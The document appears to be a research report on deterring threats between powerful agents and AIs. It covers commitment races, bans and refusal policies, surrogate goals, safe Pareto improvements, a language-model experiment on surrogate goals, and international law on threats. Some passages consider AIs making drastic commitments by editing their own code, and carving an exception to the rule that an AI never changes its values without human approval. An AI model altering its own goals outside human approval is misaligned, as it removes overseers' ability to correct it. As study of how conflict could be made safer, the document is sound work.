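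Some threateners also don't respond to incentives. They may act from hatred or have inherited a commitment that nobody can now undo. Bob gains nothing by refusing them. If they make up more than a tenth of those who would threaten a known conceder, he loses more by refusing everyone than by conceding to everyone.

The natural remedy is for the target to concede only to threateners who would have acted the same way whatever the target did. But then other threateners would want to imitate them or become like them. Writers on this subject compare a threatener who can't be influenced to a rock with an ultimatum painted on it, because nobody can bargain with a rock.

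*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence, includes an exchange about whether to refuse a "rock", meaning someone who has bound themselves to a threat and will not respond to refusal. One commenter argues that refusing makes sense because it punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If many rocks turned out to be threateners in disguise, people would grow suspicious of all of them, and the disguise would stop working. The reply was that this argument has a gap, because it seems safe to yield to someone who bound herself before she knew anything about her target, since the target's yielding can't have encouraged her. If many targets reason this way, people who bind themselves early and in ignorance will gain an advantage.

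Mistakes are probably a bigger danger than rocks. Because Alice loses so little by threatening Bob, she will do it even if she has little hope of success. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that he will refuse, she still gains 0.1 on average by threatening him, although she expects to carry out the threat nine times in ten. If everyone always refused but threateners were only 90% sure of this, they would make threats and carry out every one. If everyone conceded instead, threats would be common but nobody would harm any animals. Refusal reduces the number of threats but makes each remaining one much more dangerous.

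Targets would also find it hard to convince others that they will refuse. Baumann points out that everyone benefits from seeming to refuse threats, whatever their real policy, so a rational threatener will give little weight to announcements. Convincing a threatener would take evidence that someone who secretly meant to concede could not easily produce.

DiGiovanni draws a related distinction between what is best in hindsight and what is best given what one knew at the time. A fight always leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made. Capable parties may still fight, because each may reasonably accept some risk of it for the chance that the other side will back down.

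### Racing to commit first

Bob's refusal protects him only if Alice learns of it before she commits to her threat, and her threat works only if he learns of it before he commits to refusing, so each has a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes this problem for *consequentialists*, agents who choose by expected results and disregard how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. Between two such agents, whoever commits first has great power over the other.

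An agent loses this race if it lets what it knows about the other side's commitments shape its own, regardless of who commits earlier in time. It therefore has a reason to commit before it learns very much. Such agents would benefit as a group from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing early. Kokotajlo admits that he once resolved to be *updateless*, meaning that he would always follow the policy that looked best before he learned the facts of the situation. He is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

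Parties who don't know about each other's commitments can make conflicting ones, as when Alice commits to a threat while Bob commits to refusing. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that tries to prevent disastrous conflicts between powerful AIs, gives a similar example in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each instruct a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource, and each finds out too late that the other has done the same. They might try promising to withdraw a demand if it conflicted with the other's. But an AI known to withdraw would encourage the other to demand more, so both might prefer a commitment they couldn't revoke.

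Two parties that both commit to refusing threats can still come into conflict if they disagree about what counts as a threat. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that both commit to punishing bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. They go to war when they meet years later.

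For example, suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, neither gets anything without a deal, and Bob has no use for more than 50. Nash's rule gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides the units in proportion to the most each could get, which is 100 for Alice and 50 for Bob, so it gives her about 67 and him about 33. If each has committed to the rule that favours them, Alice thinks Bob is demanding about 17 units that belong to her, and Bob thinks the same of Alice. Neither is bluffing or being greedy by their own standards, and both refuse to give in.

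The parties could also disagree about the baseline. Alice may regard a boycott like Carol's as a threat and refuse on principle, while Carol thinks she is only choosing her suppliers. A refusal policy therefore needs a definition of a threat as much as a ban does, and without a treaty each party will write its own. A ban would give refusers a shared definition, which may be as valuable as its penalties.

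### Replies to the problem of races

One reply is that parties clever enough to make such commitments will also be clever enough to avoid these disasters. Kokotajlo answers that the advantage of committing early could lead an agent to bind itself before it has become wise. Others point out that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. He replies that an AI could make a drastic commitment by editing its own code, that some AIs would be hard to retaliate against, and that reputation may restrain them less than it restrains people. He says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is large.

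The 2025 post on superintelligence offers a more constructive answer, which is to reduce the damage when demands conflict. Suppose Alice and Bob each demand 51% of a pie without knowing what the other will demand. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point by which their own final share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%, so only 6% of the pie is lost.

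Without the second penalty, Alice could demand 70% at no risk. She would get 70% from an opponent who gives in, and against a firm opponent she would still get the same 49% as if she had made a modest demand.

Under the same rule, two parties who each demanded 60% would get 20% each, because 40 − ½(60 − 20) = 20. If each demanded two-thirds, both would get nothing. The writer first gave this approach a 75% chance of solving the problem of races, but after finding the gap about rocks claimed only that it might stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster. The approach also suits dividing resources better than handling threats against animals, where there may be no small version of the harm.

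Yudkowsky has suggested another way to soften disagreements about fairness. Each party starts from the outcome it thinks fair and prepares a list of fallbacks, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other party than the one before. If they disagree, they move down their lists until they meet. Neither gains by claiming a more selfish idea of fairness, because each step the other party takes down its list leaves the claimant worse off.

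DiGiovanni finds proposals like these promising but thinks people trust them too much. A policy of making fair demands and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness solves the problem if nearly all powerful agents adopt it or if the other side chooses its own policy as the best response to it.

He doubts that either will hold. The first would require agents who have to commit before they can talk to reason in almost the same way. Even if they followed the same decision theory, they might describe the situation differently or have learned from different opponents. The second is doubtful because Bob deliberately doesn't adjust his policy to Alice's, to keep her from exploiting him. She may do the same and commit to a large demand, believing that many targets will give in. This seems to be the strongest objection to relying on refusal, since every argument for Bob to commit without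 regard to Alice also applies to her.

DiGiovanni applies a similar criticism to the lists of fallbacks. He imagines a well-meaning AI bargaining with one that wants only to make paperclips. The paperclip maker may expect the well-meaning AI to back down if a fight would be destructive. If the paperclip maker agrees to use the lists, a fight becomes less likely and less terrible, so the well-meaning AI can risk demanding more. The paperclip maker therefore opts out. The well-meaning AI could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded in a situation that never arose. Ord found the same problem of counterfactual trust in moral trade.

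Despite this, DiGiovanni expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. Greedy demands are riskier than fair ones because fewer partners will accept them. If he is right, refusal would probably deter most threats. That may not be enough for people who weigh bad outcomes heavily, since by their values even a few threats that are carried out could spoil an otherwise excellent future.

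Refusal and a ban also strengthen each other. Suppose a ban imposed an average penalty of 4.5 on anyone who made a threat, which is too little to deter Alice if she expects Bob to concede. Her threat would then be worth making only if he conceded more than half the time, instead of more than one time in 11. Bob could refuse less often and still deter her, and it would matter less if Alice misjudged him. If she were 90% sure he would refuse, for example, she would make the threat without the ban but not with it.

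### A duty not to threaten and a duty not to concede

A treaty could forbid parties to make threats, to give in to them, or both. In *Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures*, Baumann compares the choice to saving lives in a war by influencing ordinary soldiers. One could make them less likely to be killed or less likely to kill. Across all soldiers, expected kills equal expected deaths, so the two are equally valuable for a soldier picked at random. Similarly, every threat that is carried out has a threatener and a target, and changing either one's behaviour could have prevented it.

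The argument holds only for a party picked at random, and a ban would attract exposed parties more than parties like Alice. A duty not to threaten would then mostly bind people who are unlikely to make threats. A duty not to concede would make signatories less attractive targets for everyone, including outsiders. Baumann similarly argues that if a few bad actors cause most of the harm in the future, and we have less influence over them than over others, it is more important to change how their targets respond.

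There is also a good argument that conceding wrongs other people. When Bob pays Alice, he saves himself 90 but shows her that threats against people like him work, so some of the harm falls on the next target. Each target may therefore prefer to concede even though all of them would be better off if nobody did. A duty not to concede could correct this, as some governments try to do by forbidding ransom payments. Bob might even welcome the duty. If breaking it would be worse for him than the harm Alice threatens, she can see that he won't pay.

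But the penalty for giving in would have to be severe. Once Alice has committed herself, only a penalty above 90 would change Bob's mind, whereas a penalty just over 10 would deter Alice from threatening if the parties could always catch her. It seems wrong to impose the heavier penalty on the party who did nothing to start the affair, and the animals would suffer if he obeyed the ban. A penalty would also give Bob a reason to hide what happened. If only threatening is banned, he is the best witness against Alice, but if giving in is also an offence, they will both want to keep it secret.

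A general duty not to threaten has another advantage for parties whose values are rare. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann distinguishes disapproval of a particular threat from disapproval of extortion itself. If Alice extorts Bob by threatening a kind of creature that only he cares about, nobody else will be outraged by the threatened harm, but others may still object to the extortion.

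The reasoning that leads Bob to refuse may even give some parties a reason never to threaten. Baumann considers an updateless agent who believes that others decide in much the same way. Before it knew its position, this agent was as likely to be a target as a threatener, and because threats destroy more than they create, it would have wanted everyone to renounce them. It might keep to that policy even after learning that it could profit from a threat. This depends on a strong link between its decisions and other people's, which Alice may not believe exists.

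The parties could get part of the benefit of a duty not to concede, without punishing targets, by treating any concession made under threat as void and returning the resources to Bob whenever they found out. Alice would expect to gain less, so her threat would be worth making only if Bob were more likely to concede. If the parties recovered half of all such concessions, for example, the chance of concession she needed would rise from one in 11 to one in six. Bob would also have good reason to report her, at least after the animals were safe. But if Alice expected him to report her, she might keep the animals as hostages after he conceded, or demand something that nobody could give back.

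## Surrogate goals: making a carried-out threat harmless

Bans and refusal policies aim to make threats rarer, but they don't help the animals if Alice threatens them, Bob refuses and she carries out the threat. Even careful parties could reach this outcome by misjudging each other. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that Bob adopts in the hope that Alice will threaten it instead of the animals, chosen so that nobody suffers if she carries out the threat.

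According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work at the centre in 2016, and Baumann coined the name in a 2017 post. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

### Moving the threat

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a woman who fears death threats and changes her own goals so that she also cares strongly that nobody makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still pay, because she dreads the sphere, but if she refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the only result is a metal sphere.

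In the standard example, suppose Bob comes to dread Alice destroying her own resources to pressure him. By his original values, that destruction is neither good nor bad, since she would have spent the resources on things he doesn't care about. Mistreating the animals would use up 1 unit of her resources, and he reacts to a threat to destroy 1 unit exactly as he would to the threat against the animals. Suppose also that he refuses one threat in five, and that Alice always carries out a threat he refuses. The table shows Bob's results by his original values.

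| Bob's answer | Alice threatens the animals | Alice threatens to destroy a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Concedes (80%) | Alice 10, Bob −10 | Alice 10, Bob −10 |
| Refuses (20%) | Alice −1, Bob −100 | Alice −1, Bob 0 |
| Average | Alice 7.8, Bob −28 | Alice 7.8, Bob −8 |

Bob's expected loss falls from 28 to 8, and Alice does as well as before. If Alice lost slightly less by carrying out the harmless threat, 0.9 instead of 1, her expected gain would be 7.82 and she would prefer the harmless threat. Bob's remaining loss of 8 comes entirely from concessions. Baumann says that surrogate goals leave this part of the problem unsolved, and that extortionists could still grow more powerful on what they collect.

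Bob can't get this result by pretending to mind if Alice destroys her resources. He would refuse every time, and once she realised he was pretending, she would go back to threatening the animals. He has to actually mind, or let someone who does decide for him. Baumann doubts that people can change their goals on purpose, although a whole society might instil an odd goal in its children. He tentatively suggests that outrage over the burning of flags or holy books works a little like a surrogate goal for the success of a country or a religion. An AI system that manages resources for someone seems a better candidate, since its designers could build in the extra goal from the start.

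### What has to go right

Baumann thinks a surrogate goal should leave threats about as attractive to the threatener as before. If it made them less attractive, threateners would have a reason to punish anyone who adopted one. They would punish Bob by harming the animals, since nothing else could deter him while he was deciding whether to adopt the goal. If it made threats more attractive, Bob would face more of them. Platinum spheres could do either, depending on the price of platinum and whether the law punishes threats to make them. Destroying resources is more predictable, because Alice always gives up one unit for each unit she destroys. Bob would still need to know how much harm she could have done with that unit, which will change with technology.

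*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) states the condition more exactly, calling Bob's policy *concession-equivalent* if he is as likely to give in to a harmless threat as to an equally credible harmful one that would be slightly worse for Alice to carry out. The small difference gives her a reason to switch to the harmless threat. A larger difference could make up for the risk that Bob's policy is not what he says it is.

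Alice must also believe that Bob has adopted the new goal. If he has but she thinks he is bluffing, she will threaten the animals, and he will react as he always would have, so he is no worse off. But once he has adopted the goal, he has a reason to hide it, because anyone who knows about it can use it against him. Baumann therefore advises announcing the change before making it.

A surrogate goal can be hard to make believable because people usually learn what others value by watching what they do. Ideally, the goal should affect Bob's behaviour only when somebody threatens him, since otherwise he would waste effort preventing harmless events. But then Alice sees him protect animals every day and never sees him protect the surrogate. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, concludes that Bob might have to put some resources into the surrogate goal to convince others, unless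 they can inspect his goals directly, as they might with some AI systems.

One way to limit the waste is to make the goal dormant, so that Bob minds the destruction of resources only when it is part of a threat. This requires him to tell threats from offers, which raises the same difficulties as it would under a ban.

Alice might also threaten both targets at once to maximize the pressure on Bob. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that anyone who wants to raise the stakes can do so harmlessly by destroying more. The surrogate and original goals should also be largely unrelated, or a single act could damage both.

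Surrogate goals seem hardest to use when one threat can target many people, which would be normal for universe-wide values. A threat against the animals puts pressure on everyone who cares about them, while a threat against Bob's private surrogate goal puts pressure only on him, so Alice may prefer to threaten the animals. Baumann proposes that parties adopt surrogate goals as similar to one another as their original goals are. People who care about the same animals would then share a surrogate, but each would gain by quietly choosing a rarer one that attracts fewer threats. A treaty could help by publishing a common list of surrogates, though it would also have to stop people from choosing surrogates outside it.

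Even a well-chosen surrogate goal may not last. Anyone whose surrogate goal makes them truly dread the destruction of resources has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to delete it. Yudkowsky considered this a fatal flaw, but Baumann thinks it can be overcome, for instance if Bob commits to not changing his goals again. An updateless agent could treat threats against the surrogate as serious without changing its goals.

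Baumann also describes a more ambitious version, in which carrying out the threat does something good by the target's original values. For example, Bob might come to dread Alice building animal sanctuaries to put pressure on him. If he refused her demands and she built them, the world would be better than before. Baumann considers this version particularly brittle.

### When Alice knows more than Bob

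Bob can only estimate the downsides of each kind of threat for Alice. She may have allies who would object to cruelty but not to waste, or customers who would object to neither. If the harmful threat has smaller downsides for her, she will make it.

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models the resulting choice. Bob can lower Alice's average cost for the harmless threat, which raises the chance that she chooses it. But the lower cost also strengthens her bargaining position, and under Nash's rule she gains half of the saving. The next table applies the paper's formulas to the standard example, where Bob's refusals expose him to an expected loss of 20 through harm to the animals. It assumes that Alice's threat is fully credible and that her true cost for each kind of threat varies independently around Bob's estimate, with a standard deviation of 1 unit.

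| Average saving to Alice from the harmless threat | Chance that she chooses it | Expected harm avoided, out of 20 | Expected extra concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 76% | 15.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 92% | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 98% | 19.7 | 1.5 |

On these figures, Bob should reduce the burden on Alice of carrying out the harmless threat by about three units, because any further reduction would lose him more than it protected. Baumann concludes that Bob can't have both a high chance of shifting the threat to the surrogate goal and a negligible loss of bargaining power. If the possible harm were only slightly worse than conceding, a surrogate goal might not be worth adopting. It probably would be for parties who give great weight to bad outcomes.

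Alice may also be unsure how much Bob cares about the surrogate goal. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) considers a threatener choosing between a goal she understands well and a new one whose importance to the target she has to guess. Suppose, for example, that her payoff is 1 − 1/*x* when her leverage is *x*, so she does very badly against a target who hardly cares and gains little from extra leverage once she has enough. If she knows that threatening the animals gives her a leverage of 1, her payoff is 0. If threatening the surrogate goal gives her a leverage of either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chances, her average leverage is still 1, but her expected payoff is −1/3, so she threatens the animals. Bob would have to raise the surrogate's leverage by more than a third to attract her. A threatener who liked gambling would need less persuading.

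### Improvements that are safe for everyone

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement" in 2022. In their theory, people send representatives to bargain for them and may agree to give those representatives goals that differ from their own.

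The theory needs only two main assumptions about the representatives. They never choose an option if another would be better for them whatever the other side does. They also play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Nobody has to predict how a particular negotiation would have gone, something parties in a dispute can't agree on.

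*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example that needs no representatives. Alice and Bob can each stand firm or give way in a dispute. Bob could also abandon his claim entirely, which would give Alice a payoff of 8 and leave him with nothing. He would never do this on his own, because giving way is always better for him. The table lists Alice's payoff first.

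| What they choose | Ordinary dispute | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both stand firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Alice stands firm, Bob gives way | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Alice gives way, Bob stands firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both give way | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If each expects to stand firm while the other gives way, each expects a payoff of 5. No settlement can give both that much, because their payoffs never total more than 8. They can still sign a contract under which each writes "firm" or "give way" on a piece of paper and they reveal their choices together. If either has written "give way", Bob abandons his claim and Alice pays him enough to produce the payoffs in the last column. If both have written "firm", a lottery decides between a real clash, with probability 5/12, and both giving way.

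Each payoff under the contract is half the ordinary one plus 2.5, so the incentives are unchanged and the players should choose as they would have without it. Whatever those choices are, neither player ends up worse off, and a clash does much less harm.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld call such an exchange of paper a *token game*. They found that safe improvements were much more common in randomly generated games when payments were allowed. Almost any dispute would have a safe improvement if the parties could also sell an outsider a contract whose value depended on the result. The exceptions are essentially disputes in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

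A contract like this wouldn't protect the animals. If Alice and Bob simply agreed that she would destroy a unit of resources whenever he refused, and Bob decided for himself, he would always refuse, so she wouldn't sign. Improving every outcome in proportion doesn't work either. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, with two players, this is possible only if at most one possible outcome is already efficient, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. The threat game has two efficient outcomes, one where Alice makes no threat and one where Bob concedes. A surrogate goal avoids the problem because whoever answers Alice really dreads the harmless act.

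The weakness of a surrogate goal is that outsiders have to verify it. In an earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) point out that it takes great transparency to show that a representative follows its assigned goals. They think this may be unattainable when people with a stake in the result make the decisions themselves. By contrast, anyone can watch what the parties to a token game do and check whether they kept their contract, so courts could enforce it.

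### Renegotiating after a clash

Parties could also keep their ordinary strategies and agree on what to do if those strategies lead to conflict. DiGiovanni's agenda gives the example of a *simulated conflict*, in which parties whose talks fail accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. It cites single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies this idea for parties who act through computer programs that can read each other's code. A *renegotiation program* follows its party's ordinary strategy unless the other program is also a renegotiation program. In that case, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their ordinary strategies. If the result would be wasteful, it moves to a better one, provided both programs have named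 the same replacement.

In their example, two people use AI assistants to arrange a meeting. The first time slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Renegotiation programs would move them to the third slot.

Under certain assumptions, a party can always safely accept a fallback that gives it the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the example, this is the payoff of 1 that each person would get by accepting the other's favourite slot. Nobody who renegotiates this way ends up worse off than if they had conceded fully. Offering the fallback also doesn't reward stubbornness, because it gives the other side no more than full concession would. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that this payoff is the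 most their method can guarantee, because parties may still fail to agree on anything better.

If Alice's demand is fixed at 10, the fallback after a refused threat would be for Bob to lose 10 units that she doesn't receive. He would do as badly as if he had conceded, she would do no better than if she had never threatened him, and the animals would be safe. If Bob refuses one threat in five, his expected loss would be 10 instead of 28, and her expected gain would be 8 instead of 7.8. But refusals would no longer cost Alice anything, so even a small chance of a concession would make her threat worthwhile, which would weaken Bob's refusal policy.

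The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the parties can read each other's programs precisely, submit their own independently, and believe that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni's agenda lists these assumptions as topics for further work. It adds that one of the published programs needs correcting because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

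### Whether parties demand more when conflict is cheap

Harmless conflict could make parties greedy, much as insurance can make people careless. With a working surrogate goal, Bob loses 10 if he concedes and nothing if he refuses. He must react as if refusing were terrible, but when he chooses an agent to act for him, he will notice that a tougher one saves him money. Even if nobody chooses tough agents on purpose, they will spread if many parties use agents and copy the ones that do best.

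This makes Alice worse off, and if she expects it, she has a reason to ignore the surrogate goal and threaten the animals. That could leave Bob worse off than if he had never tried the scheme. If an agent refused nine in ten threats against the animals, Bob's expected loss would be 91, compared with 28 at the start.

So Alice will want an assurance that Bob's demands and refusals are what they would have been anyway. DiGiovanni describes two versions. *Participation independence* means that a party makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the scheme. *Foreknowledge independence* means that it makes the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join. Suppose a party demands 60% of a resource from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% if it hadn't been counting on the scheme to soften any conflict. That party satisfies the first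 condition but violates the second.

The first condition is enough for the result on renegotiation. It is still unclear whether the parties also need the second condition, which would be much harder to check. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who expects to hand their affairs to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years and makes many decisions differently in the meantime. To rule this out, Alice would have to know how Bob would have behaved over those 20 years in a world without surrogate goals, which is much harder than Ord's problem of counterfactual trust.

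The best remedy may be to adopt the surrogate goal first, then let the agent that has it make all later bargaining decisions. That agent wants to avoid the harmless act as much as the harmful one, so it has no reason to become tougher. This works only if Bob really hands over those decisions, including the choice of later agents.

Oesterheld has also identified a gap in the argument for adopting surrogate goals at all. A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone better off than their default way of bargaining would, but Bob may have options that are better still. A surrogate goal cuts his expected loss from 28 to 8, but a refusal policy that Alice foresaw would cut it to 0. Proving that the surrogate goal beats the default therefore doesn't show that he should choose it over refusing. One possible answer is for Bob to adopt the surrogate first and then consider other commitments, since he can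 refuse threats against the surrogate too, and his mistakes will then be harmless. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer another answer with an improvement that works on top of any strategy, so Bob doesn't have to choose between them.

If the order matters this much, parties could lose the option by accident, which is the main worry in the 2026 agenda. The agenda says that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements of their own accord, but that they or their developers may first make hasty commitments that rule them out. For example, a developer might require that an AI never change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed the people who could give approval, this rule would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal that everyone would have wanted. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case. The centre plans to test whether AI models recommend such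 commitments, and to write a case for AI companies to keep the option open where this requires little sacrifice.

Treaty drafters could make the same mistake with a general rule against manufactured preferences, or one that fixed each party's values at signing, because either would also outlaw surrogate goals. The sample clause avoids this because it applies only to tastes that a party uses to justify a harmful act.

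### An experiment with language models

Researchers can now test whether an agent can react to a harmless threat as it would to a harmful one. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The surrogate goal they chose was preventing people from burning money.

They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. Each scenario had three versions. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours, at a stated cost to itself. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same sum of its own money. The third version of each scenario contained a threat that no sensible target would care about, such as spending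 money on baking pineapple pizzas.

At first, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers adjusted the basic instructions until the models gave varied answers and mostly ignored pointless threats, and then compared four methods.

- *Simple prompting*: explain surrogate goals to the model and tell it to adopt one.
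- *Three steps*: ask the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, have it rewrite any such threat as the ordinary one, and then ask for a response to the rewritten text. Each request starts afresh, so the model doesn't know in the last step that the threat was harmless.
- *Three steps with a trained translator*: do the same, but first train a model on examples of the rewriting.
- *Fine-tuning*: train the model further on examples, so that it responds directly to a surrogate threat as it would to the ordinary one.

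For each scenario, they sampled 20 answers and recorded how often the model gave in. Their main measure was the squared difference between how often the original model gave in to the ordinary threat and how often the changed model gave in to the surrogate threat, averaged over the scenarios. An average of 0.001 would correspond to a gap of about three percentage points. They corrected for chance variation in small samples, which would otherwise have made the models look less consistent than they were.

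Fine-tuning matched the two rates best, with the three-step method close behind, and both left the response to ordinary threats almost unchanged. Simple prompting did much worse with every model. Fine-tuning a model worked better with examples of its own answers than with examples from a stronger model.

They then tested for side effects, since an agent shouldn't go out of its way to stop money from burning in ordinary life. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, depending on the model. Simple prompting changed them by a little over 5% when the models reasoned in writing before answering and by more than 10% when they didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%.

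Fine-tuning and the three-step method caused little or no loss on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Simple prompting made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus score much worse, apparently because it refused to answer more often, but did not lower GPT-4's scores. Simple prompting also lowered a few models' scores on a test of truthfulness, and it made GPT-4 refuse much more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements. The researchers concluded that the three-step method was best overall.

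The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and even their strongest models are far behind those of late 2026. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models would presumably follow the instructions better. They might also be more likely to realize that a burnt banknote harms nobody. That is a reason to prefer the three-step method, which hides this fact from the model when it decides.

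The experiment covered only the target's side. No threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or whether to switch to it, and the target could only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues note that real targets have other responses. A business facing negative advertising could run positive advertisements, and Bob might try to smuggle the animals out. It isn't clear what the equivalent responses would be if the threatener were instead threatening to burn its own money.

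### Surrogate goals alongside a ban

A ban will sometimes fail, and surrogate goals would limit the damage when it does. Suppose 1% of all resources went to executed threats, as in the earlier calculation, but every threat targeted a surrogate goal. The 1% would be wasted instead of producing suffering, and someone who weighs bads 100 times as heavily as goods would value the future at 0.99 instead of −0.01. People who put separate limits on how much goods and bads can count would benefit much less unless nearly every threat targeted a surrogate goal.

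Once Bob adopts a surrogate goal, it is one of his values, so the sample clause would forbid threats against it too. A slightly lower penalty for these harmless threats seems best. If the penalties were equal, the ban would give Alice no reason to prefer a harmless threat. If only harmful threats were penalised, the ban would push her towards the surrogate but let her extort Bob without penalty. If the average penalty were 4.5 for a harmful threat and 4 for a harmless one, her expected gain of 7.8 would fall to 3.3 and 3.8 respectively, and she would choose the harmless kind if she made a threat at all.

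Surrogate goals would not stop Alice from extracting concessions, and they might make the ban harder to agree on. Bob could give Alice 9.45 to sign the ban because he loses 14.5 on average from threats. With a perfect surrogate goal he would lose only 9.5, so a deal would still be possible but would leave almost no surplus. Two parties exposed to each other's threats would each gain 0.05 from a ban instead of 5.05, and might decide that the ban wasn't worth the inspections.

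Bargaining over the ban therefore goes best before anyone has a surrogate goal, but surrogate goals may work only if parties adopt them before making any other commitments. Settling both in the same agreement would avoid having to choose which comes first.

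## Existing bans on threats and on ransom payments

International law has generally banned states from threatening one another since 1945, and several governments have forbidden people to pay kidnappers or hackers. These rules are the closest thing to a trial of a universal ban on threats and of a duty not to give in to them, which some people would add to the ban. However, nobody wrote the rules for a party that threatens to do harm inside its own borders.

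### The UN Charter

Before the Second World War, governments treated the threat of war as an ordinary tool of policy. In 1945, Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter required members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence. A state may still threaten force that it could lawfully use, either in self-defence or with the approval of the UN Security Council. Most lawyers take "force" to mean armed force, so a state can also threaten to end trade. The sample clause in this report has similar exceptions for defence and for withholding goods.

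Kleczkowska (2023), in *Threats of Force and International Law*, examined how governments have treated the ban on threats of force. She counted something as a threat only if a state or international organisation had called it one, usually because the target had complained to the Security Council. She found that states often break the rule and rarely offer a legal justification, and that international bodies usually do no more than note the complaint. Her cases leave out targets that kept quiet, so there were probably more breaches than she found.

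Sometimes nobody mentions the ban. When the United States and North Korea exchanged threats for months in 2017 and 2018, neither government accused the other of breaking it, and the Security Council tightened its sanctions on North Korea without referring to it. International officials have also welcomed some threats. After a shell hit a market in Sarajevo in 1994, the UN Secretary-General reported that an agreement between the Bosnian government and Serb forces had become possible only because NATO threatened to intervene.

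The Security Council may declare that a threat endangers peace, order the threatener to stop and impose sanctions. Kleczkowska thinks states grossly underuse these powers. States have sometimes relied on military force to counter threats instead. In October 1994, Iraq moved tens of thousands of soldiers towards Kuwait, apparently to make the UN lift economic sanctions. The United States prepared at least 36,000 troops to respond, and Iraq withdrew without getting any relief. It isn't clear that Article 2(4) contributed much to this result, except perhaps by making it easier for other states to support the American response.

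### Treaties signed under threat

Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was obtained through an unlawful threat or use of force, so the concessions in it are not binding.

According to Kleczkowska, the threat need only have had a decisive influence on the target's decision to accept the treaty. The target doesn't have to show that it had no choice. The whole treaty is void, including any harmless parts, and the target can't confirm it later, because a threatener could extort the confirmation too. Lawful threats don't void a treaty, so a state that defeats an aggressor can still impose lasting peace terms. Most lawyers think the rule doesn't cover economic pressure.

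When states negotiated the convention, their main worry was who would decide whether a threat had produced a treaty. Britain wanted an objective procedure, and Canada feared that states would judge their own cases. Kleczkowska thinks that states haven't abused the rule since then, but they haven't used it much either. In 1973, West Germany and Czechoslovakia agreed that the Munich Agreement of 1938, which Germany had obtained by threatening force, was void. In 1999, Yugoslavia refused to sign an agreement on Kosovo while NATO was threatening to bomb it, and argued that its signature would have been worthless anyway.

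Kleczkowska knows of no state that has gained territory by threats alone since the Second World War. The rule may have helped, although the general decline of conquest would explain this just as well. But a target can also concede without signing anything, for example by expelling a rebel group or dropping a policy. If Alice used a threat to make Bob stop campaigning against her farms, there would be no treaty to cancel.

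### Nuclear threats

In 1996, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. It held that if a particular use of force would be illegal, so is a threat to use it. After a 7–7 split decided by the president's casting vote, the court also held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but that it could not decide whether this was true in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. It declined to rule on deterrence, the policy of threatening in advance to retaliate against an attack.

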